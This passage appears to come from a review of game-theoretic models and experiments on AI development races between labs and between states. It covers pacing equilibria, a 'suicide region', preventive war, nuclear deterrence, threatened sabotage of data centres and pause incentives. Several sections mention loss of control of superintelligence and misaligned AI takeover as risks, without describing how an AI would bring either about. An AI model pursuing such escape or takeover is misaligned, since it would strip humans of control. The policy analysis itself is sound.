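The size of the prize mainly affects the second boundary. If *α* rises to 0.50 and *β* to 0.46, the difference is still 0.04, so the benefit of mutual restraint is unchanged and the firms gain from pacing together at the same 2% hazard as before. But a one-year lead now gives a firm 2.6 times its rival's profit instead of 1.2 times, and racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 25% a year. Mistrust can therefore prevent restraint over a much wider range of hazards.

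### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm always sees the other's capability. In practice, AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unobserved for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

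Pacing is never sustainable below the first boundary and always sustainable above the second, whatever the lag. Between them, it is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. At a 3% hazard, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about six years with the milder rivalry (*α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.06) and about eight months with the stronger one. These limits come from illustrative values, but they show why secrecy matters more when the prize is large.

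Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR access to systems still in development. They assume that a hidden model does no harm before deployment. If hidden models were dangerous too, a secret race would also expose both firms to a risk that only one of them knew about.

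*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) presents a companion model in which stopping is permanent and all the danger comes from developing new technology, so the hazard ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. A higher hazard makes that point come earlier. With one set of values from the paper, doubling the hazard halves the time until the firms reach it.

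If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Every equilibrium has this outcome if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency does not always help, because each firm loses less by letting the other stop first. If both wait, neither stops early.

### The suicide region

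David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy AGI.

The first of two states to deploy becomes the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and creates a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

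leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however severe the catastrophe.

In a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) with a cost of 8, an 80% chance of safety and damage of 100, a state prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 10, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 35. If the prize is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each state wants to lead even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 10 to 35, the suicide region. If the damage rises to 300, the region grows to between 10 and 85, because greater damage raises the prize needed for a positive expected payoff but doesn't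 change the prize above which a state prefers to lead.

Restraint is harder to sustain if a state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. It then sees deploying first as a way to protect everyone, and the greater the possible damage, the stronger this motive. In the example, a state that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance would deploy for a prize of 3.75 instead of 10.

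### Why the two models disagree about danger

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike keeps the status quo. The damage then counts only against striking, so it deters. With the same numbers, a first strike would require a prize of 35, and that threshold would rise with the damage. The opposite result for AGI comes from one assumption, that a state cannot keep the status quo by holding back because its rival will deploy.

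If both states instead got 0 when neither deployed, then at a prize of 20, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too, since deploying would lose it 12. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium, and a larger catastrophe would make deploying first less attractive. Tan deliberately leaves out this possibility because the model is about a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default.

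Fudenberg and Koh let rivals watch and respond, and find that either racing or restraint can result. Their racing equilibrium has an effect similar to Tan's cancellation. When two firms are level and one will race regardless, the other cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, so the hazard gives it no reason to slow. But their firms can change speed at any time in response to each other, and a firm that falls behind still earns a profit. Tan's states make one irrevocable move, after which the follower gets almost nothing.

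Tan's model is the better guide if rivals cannot observe each other or cannot reverse what they have done. Years of development in which companies repeatedly release new models look more like Fudenberg and Koh's game. The last step may still resemble Tan's model if one deployment could settle the contest.

Tan cites the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025, amid warnings about existential risk, as consistent with the suicide region. This is weak evidence, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also race if they thought the hazard was low or if they expected each other to race.

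A serious but survivable accident would be more informative. Tan expects such an accident to change little unless governments respond by altering the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced firms the hazard was higher could make pacing possible, or even make permanent racing untenable. If developers slowed down after such an accident without any new penalty or agreement, that would be evidence that shared danger deters at least some of them.

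### Putting numbers on a race between three labs

Neither model shows how much risk comes from competition in practice. Gan tries to calculate this using the three-lab scenario in which racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

Labs choose their speed by weighing delay against danger. At the racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.083. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the labs would slow down until another month of delay lowered it by only 0.0025, which equals their loss from getting profits a month later.

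A lab that decides for itself counts only a third of the hazard that it creates, because the other two bear the rest. For that reason alone, it would stop slowing down at 0.0075. A lab that also competes for the prize stops at 0.083. Most of the difference therefore comes from the contest. The resulting outcomes are:

| | Computing power for capability research | Time to the end of the takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
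|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No contest for the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month path has a 5.8% risk. The risk falls to 4.1% only if the common rule also raises the safety share from 5% to 25%, which also changes the research share.

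Labs that devote 0.06% of their computing power to capability research have almost stopped doing it. They still finish only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of what they do, which makes it about 2,900 times as large after 69 months. Investors probably would not pay for such growth while research had nearly stopped. The rule that allows a delay of a year seems more realistic, and it reduces risk by 28 percentage points.

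### How far to trust the calculation

The racing speed and the 75% risk are scenario judgements, and Gan fitted the contest sensitivity (how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning) to that speed. At the fitted value, which is moderate, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. So in this scenario the race can be very dangerous without being winner-takes-all. But the result is sensitive to the fitted value. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs would spend 8% on capability research, take 29 months and run a 49% risk. If it counted for twice as much, they would spend 95%, the maximum, and run an 81% risk.

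Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk at full speed, taken from the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over before 2100. Gan then refits the contest sensitivity so that the labs still spend 50% on capability research.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| **Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first** | 91% | 69% |
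| **Share attributed to the contest if the labs already count the full hazard** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two** | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates is three times as willing to take risks for any gain, including a better chance at the prize. If it counted the full hazard but still competed, it would spend 3.1% on capability research in either scenario. In the 25% case, ignoring harm to others explains more of the gap, on average, than competition does. The conclusion that competition for the prize causes most of the risk therefore holds only in the more pessimistic scenario.

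### One careful lab, or a rule for all

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share and the other two are free to choose theirs, in the 75% scenario those two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the first lab instead cut its share only to 10%, the other two would cut theirs to 46% and the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut their shares to 10%.

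A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord leaves the incentive to race intact. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would drop from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. The accord could still do some good, but the calculation doesn't estimate how well its audits would work.

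Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, partly because the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff. They can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. If labs could observe each other and respond in these ways, a promise of restraint might hold.

Immediate open publication would change the labs' incentives without imposing a limit on speed. It would stop any lab from pulling ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three labs at once. The benefit of earlier arrival and the added danger would then be shared in the same proportion, so each lab would balance the two as a common rule does. Removing only the contest would leave research at 0.33%, while full publication would lower it to 0.06%. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published discoveries without joining the arrangement.

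### The prize, visibility and the pace of safety work

In all these models, restraint is harder when the prize for being ahead is larger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can remain stuck in a race at higher hazards when the prize is larger, and Gan's labs do more research when a head start counts for more. Tan's suicide region disappears if the follower gets a large enough share. In the numerical example, if the follower got 42%, the states would wait until the prize was worth 60, the point at which deployment would benefit them jointly. Tan also considers making a state deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay.

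Seeing what rivals are doing also generally helps, but only if there is time to respond. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that when states agree to pause, growing computing power shortens this time, because a secret project would sooner reach the frontier at which development paused. In Armstrong's model, public knowledge of capabilities often made the race more dangerous, but the teams had no later chance to react. Firms that can react use the same knowledge to detect a broken promise. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, when it shows that nobody is near AGI, but thinks that close to the end it could panic a laggard into deploying an unsafe system.

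Faster safety work lowers the risk in Gan's model, even though labs offset 26% to 34% of the improvement by racing harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also means firms lose less by slowing down, because they can advance faster while keeping pace with safety research. In Tan's model, raising the chance of safety from 80% to 90% would lead states to deploy for a slightly smaller prize, but it would shrink the suicide region from prizes between 10 and 35 to prizes between 9 and 20.

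## Theories of rivalry between states: when an AI race upsets the balance of power

A state that falls behind in an AI race can hurry, wait or give up, as a company can, but it can also attack its rival before the gap widens. Theorists of war have explained why a state might do this even when both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. States sometimes fail to reach one, often because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. But Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that they may also fight when they know everything about each other, because one cannot trust the other to keep the settlement.

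Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. Both it and its rival would like a guarantee that it will not exploit the rival later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an academic's post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state dominates. No court or police force stands above states to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it may lead the declining state to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

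Powell restates a model that James Fearon published in 1995. Each year in the model, two states divide a stake worth 1. If they fight a war, the winner takes the whole stake in every later year, less a share *d* that the fighting destroys. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. A payoff next year counts *δ* times as much as the same payoff this year.

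If the declining state fights now, it expects

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*).

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole stake. From next year, the rising state can secure *p*₂(1 − *d*) a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *δ*(1 − *p*₂(1 − *d*))/(1 − *δ*).

Fighting is the better choice when the first expression is larger, which simplifies to

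(1 − *d*)(*δp*₂ − *p*₁) > *d*.

Suppose *p*₁ is 0.5, *δ* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, the left side of the inequality is 0.198, which exceeds 0.1. The declining state expects 4.5 from war and at most 3.52 from peace, so it fights. If the chance is about to rise only to 0.55, the left side is slightly below zero, so the states can find a bargain both prefer to war.

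In the first case, each state expects 4.5 from fighting, less than the 5 it would get from a permanent even split. But a year later the rising state could expect 7.2 from a war, so it would no longer accept an even split.

### What makes a shift dangerous

In this model, a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If the rising state's chance of winning climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 in six yearly steps of 0.05, the condition for war would not hold in any year, because the declining state would lose less from each step than from a war. If the whole shift took weeks, *δ* would be close to 1, and with *d* at 0.1, a jump of just over 11 percentage points would be enough for war.

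If war destroys half the stake or more, no shift in power can satisfy the condition, even one from certain defeat to certain victory. Nuclear weapons prevent war in roughly this way in such a model. But the formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. Suppose that a war now would destroy half the stake, while AI would later let the rising state win with 95% probability and destroy only 5% of the stake. With *p*₁ and *δ* as before, the declining state expects 2.5 from fighting now and at most 1.88 from peace. A deterrent that works today may therefore fail to prevent a war if its owner expects to lose the deterrent.

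Powell shows that similar problems arise when a concession itself changes the balance of power. For example, a state that gave its rival advanced chips to keep the peace would face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation. Even without a shift in power, a state may prefer to fight if arming indefinitely to protect the status quo would be a greater burden than removing the threat. An AI arms race with no end in sight could lead some governments to make that comparison.

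### Whether AI would cause such a shift

Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are exceedingly rare. People who fear an AI race expect it to be an exception. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. During the Cold War, the superpowers had much longer to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up channels for talking in a crisis.

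Brundage makes the comparison with AI companies, whose competitive positions already change this fast. Military power usually changes more slowly, because armies take time to adopt new systems and, as Fearon points out in the same collection, a new weapon needs factories and production processes. If those steps take years, the rival has time to respond, and a sudden advance in software shifts military strength only gradually.

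A preventive war also requires the declining state to see the shift coming. According to Brundage, governments can roughly estimate how much computing power their rivals have, but find it harder to tell who controls it, what it is used for and how efficient the algorithms are. This uncertainty may delay a panic, but it can cause war in another way.

Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to have a 50% or an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the stake. A rival with the lower chance would accept 45% of the stake, while one with the higher chance would insist on 72%. Offering 72% guarantees peace and leaves the state with 28%. Offering 45% leaves it with 55% if the rival accepts and an expected 18% if war follows, or 36.5% on average. The state does better on average with the lower offer, despite the 50% chance of war. A strong rival cannot easily prevent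 this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same claim.

AI might also make such problems easier to solve. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let states make binding commitments. Binding commitments would remove the cause of preventive war in Powell's model. But these tools would help with an AI race only if they existed, and governments trusted them, before the race shifted the balance of power.

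### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon's contribution to the Perry World House collection is the most detailed argument that AI would not overturn the balance between nuclear powers. It starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A richer rival with better drones would still have to risk its own cities to invade.

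Military strength has become less decisive in conflicts between nuclear powers, because each side can put pressure on the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, the defender could move missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

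An attacker might instead disable the enemy's command systems by hacking. But a state can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks, and the damage would be temporary unless a physical attack or a change of government followed. A computer running missile defences cannot predict the path of a hypersonic missile that changes course at random. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

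Fearon concedes that these countermeasures have their own dangers. Hidden bombs and new delivery systems could make accidents more likely, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. AI could also help a state take territory that its nuclear rival did not consider vital. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region.

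Others think that AI could give one side an overwhelming advantage. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. *Against racing to AGI* describes more gradual threats. AI could make it easier to find submarines and warheads, and swarms of small autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear threshold. Even a false belief that one side had these abilities could lead the other to put its forces on hair-trigger alert.

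Fearon also doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They compare people guessing at a superintelligence's military powers to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

Fearon replies that if a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, including controlling the minds of enemy leaders, then no policy can protect against it. He adds that racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. LawAI, a research institute, similarly argues in a commentary that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if deterrence does not survive, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins.

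Fearon's case is most convincing about the long run, because a threatened state has many cheap ways to stay dangerous. It is weaker about a sudden shift, since moving submarines to a lake takes time and new delivery systems take years to build. It also covers only the danger that one state will dominate another. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat.

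### Racing from a position of strength

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of a large lead to work on safety, and to use its position of strength to oversee an international safety regime. *Against racing to AGI* opposes this plan but gives three more arguments for it. The plan could bring the great benefits of safe AGI sooner. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of their research. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

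The plan's central problem is commitment. The United States could promise to use its lead only for safety, but China could not hold it to that promise. Rendall and colleagues observe that China would have to refrain from a preventive war while the American lead grew. Afterwards, China would have to give in to American pressure, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on an American government that wants a safety regime, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

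The plan's main assumption is that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this same advantage would provoke an attack, strain methods of controlling the AI and make a coup at home easier. On this view, the greater the advantage, the less a state should want anyone to race for it. A government would accept this argument only if it took those dangers seriously. One that expected control to be easy and its rival to do nothing would still want to race.

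*Against racing to AGI* replies that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if a state that finds a danger cannot risk stopping. Even if researchers could make AI do what its users intend, states could still start preventive wars, and whoever controls the AI could still misuse it. These problems need laws, agreements and public debate, none of which AI can speed up very much.

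The paper then revises the payoffs that seem to favour racing. The first number in each cell is one state's payoff as supporters of racing see it, and the second is the same state's payoff after the paper's corrections.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not race** | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| **State races** | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

Racing is worth less if both states race, because that is so dangerous, and if only one does, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, under the corrected numbers, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races. A state with even a slight doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race.

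The argument for restraint must then depend on the paper's other claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they roughly indicate how much influence a state would need over its rival. If racing made the rival 90% likely to race, holding back would be the better choice only if it lowered that probability below 60%. According to the paper, cooperation would also bring its own benefits, which would reduce the influence required.

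### The triple risk

Besides war and loss of control, Rendall and colleagues identify the danger that the United States could lose the race. Governments know the risks of defeat and war from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. A state with a decisive advantage might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence outside human control might take that place instead.

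The dangers also reinforce each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A state that was losing ground might also automate its decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system already automated part of the decision to launch.

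One of their remedies, sharing methods for keeping AI under control, avoids the commitment problem. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share these methods even if it doesn't trust the other's promises. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But shared safety methods would not make either side less afraid of being dominated, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model suggests that safer systems might tempt states to deploy more powerful ones.

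### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Wang propose another way to prevent a dangerous shift in power. Each great power would threaten to cripple any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. The three writers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* describes possible methods, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

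In terms of Powell's model, the threat is meant to keep *p*₂ from rising. If a state expects sabotage to stop its project, it gains little by racing. Its rival can then wait without fearing future domination and has no reason to start a larger war.

The threat is credible only if the state making it fears the rival's project enough to follow through. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore starts from the premise that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, they would have much less reason to risk an attack.

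The saboteur must also find the project. Large data centres are visible today, but better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power a given AI system needs, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that sabotage would delay superintelligence rather than stop it permanently. A state that suspected a hidden project might also bomb the wrong building. Brundage suggests accounting for how most of the advanced chips are used, so that little "dark compute" is left unexplained, but this would require the suspected state to cooperate.

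It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps, none of which obviously marks the approach of superintelligence. Both sides would need similar beliefs about which step was too dangerous, and everyone with authority over an AI project would have to know what those beliefs were. Brundage distinguishes threats that enforce agreed safety standards from a strike based only on fear. With clear standards and graded penalties, a state would know what to avoid, but rivals would first have to negotiate them.

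The most serious danger is escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and spies, a rival could stop them only with missiles, and a missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* notes that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

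This is why Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start such a war, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. But a state might take the risk once its rival's AI was plainly improving at an explosive rate, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would then be weakest early on, when limited sabotage might be enough, and strongest late, when a state might feel it had to use force.

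*Against racing to AGI* does not entirely reject deterrence, which might buy time for safety research. An unrestrained race could also end in nuclear escalation, and the paper leaves open whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous.

### When self-interest favours a pause

A threat of force may be unnecessary if both states would rather pause anyway. Roussel and colleagues model this possibility with two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each state chooses once between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing to make its system safe. The pause is temporary, and one state still builds superintelligence eventually.

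A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state, and *C* can be much larger than 1. If both states race or both pause, the front-runner's chance of winning follows the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with the capability gap as the difference in scores and 1/*σ* in place of *m*, where *σ* measures technological uncertainty. At *σ* = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives the front-runner an 88% chance of winning. If the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%.

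Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the safety of a racing state's system (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ *qW*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, the state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *sqW*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The second requirement is stricter, because a state that pauses alone gives its rival a better chance of winning. Together they produce four situations. In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.1, the formulas place them at these costs of catastrophe:

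| Situation | What the states do | Equal capability | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| **Subversion** | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| **Safe harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Equal rivals can agree to pause even when the harm from a catastrophe would be fairly low, but they need to trust each other until that harm reaches almost nine times the value of a safe win. When there is a gap of 0.2 between the rivals, the front-runner is willing to pause alone once the harm reaches 1.4 times that value, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard then has an opportunity to overtake it. Above 3.6 times, the laggard also prefers to pause, and neither needs to trust the other.

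A smaller prize makes a pause easier. For equal rivals, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because giving up safety then improves a state's chance of winning less.

The right-hand column gives some support to Aschenbrenner's preference for a clear lead, if both states fear a catastrophe enough. But the laggard in this model can only race or pause. In Powell's model, it can also fight, and a growing gap may lead it to do so. An existing lead that stays stable is therefore less dangerous than one that a rival can see growing.

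Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, which makes a pause more plausible. They point to warnings by prominent researchers, the international AI safety summits that began in 2023, and a poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The institute campaigns for a moratorium, and two of the paper's contributors are affiliated with it. The evidence also shows only concern, while *C* measures the relative value that governments place on catastrophe and defeat. Official concern can also fade. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

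The conditions that matter across these theories are:

| Condition | More stable | Less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of the power shift** | Military strength changes over years, so rivals can adapt | One state expects to fall far behind within weeks or months |
| **Nuclear deterrents** | Both sides expect their weapons to survive | One side expects AI to disarm it, rightly or wrongly |
| **Visibility** | Both can check that the other is holding back | Projects are hidden, or a state can see a rival pulling ahead but cannot get a believable promise |
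| **Use of force** | An attack would fail or bring retaliation | An attack seems likely to stop the rival at low cost |
| **Red lines** | Both know which steps would bring which response | Each side guesses what the other will tolerate |
| **Second place** | The loser stays secure and shares the benefits | The loser expects domination |
| **Cost of catastrophe** | Both leaders fear it much more than defeat | At least one leader would rather risk it than lose |

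## Experiments: people and language models in simulated races and crises

Most of the models so far assume that rivals work out their best choice. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs of a race and see what people do. The main experiment on AI races grew out of a theory that makes a weaker assumption, that players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

### When unsafe development spreads

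*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed, *s*. Two competing developers also share a benefit of 4 per round from their existing products, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability *p*, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that probability.

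In the simulations, 100 developers compete in pairs. Each developer always works safely, never works safely, or starts safely and then repeats its rival's last move. Developers tend to copy the strategies of those with higher payoffs.

If the race is short, the prize far outweighs the income from products. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both therefore do better by working safely when

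*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Unsafe work can spread even when the risk is well above that level. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. If it works safely, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it works unsafely, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much before speed and risk come into it. Safe work therefore spreads only when

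*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two formulas give these ranges:

| Risk of losing everything | What spreads | What pays developers best as a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| **33% to 78%** | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| **Above 78%** | Safe work | Safe work |

In the middle range, developers would gain from a rule that forced them all to be careful. In the lowest range, Han and colleagues advise against such a rule. But they count only the developers' payoffs, so a product that earns its makers money while harming the public would count as a success.

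The middle range widens with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe developer, who then wins. With five developers, it extends from 33% to 94%. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm the safe rival. In a short race, this doesn't change either boundary of the range, since a safe developer that has lost the race has little left to lose. Tan reached a similar conclusion about states. But in Han and colleagues' model, a disaster can only wipe out a developer's earnings, so it can never be much worse than coming second.

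In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and developers can become so cautious that they earn less than they could. If nobody inspects their work, the strategy of starting safely and then copying rivals spreads once the risk exceeds 25%, although everyone would earn more from unsafe work until the risk reached 50%. At a risk of 40%, for example, developers in a short race would gain from stricter safety rules, while those in a long race would gain from taking more risks.

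In Han and colleagues' model, every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) limits who competes with whom. The results change little if each developer competes only with four neighbours on a grid. But if a few firms have many competitors and most have only a few, unsafe work becomes rarer at almost every level of speed and risk. A regulator might then steer a whole industry through its few best-connected firms. The leading AI labs all compete with one another, though, so Han and colleagues' model probably describes them better.

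### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this theory into a game for paid volunteers recruited online. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. They then saw each other's choices. The game had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

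Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or 50 in a tie. Winners and tied players who had made unsafe choices risked a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The risk was highest for players who had been unsafe in every round, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

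These rules imply the following average earnings, in units, for players who stick to one choice throughout a nine-round game:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109 | 61 |
| **Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 49 | 27 |
| **Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12 | 6.8 |

When the maximum is 10%, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, and two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% greatly increases the expected losses from unsafe development, so one would expect players to be more cautious.

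After the first round, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that the groups would differ. Before the race, players had also chosen among six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one. Those who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely, contrary to a second prediction.

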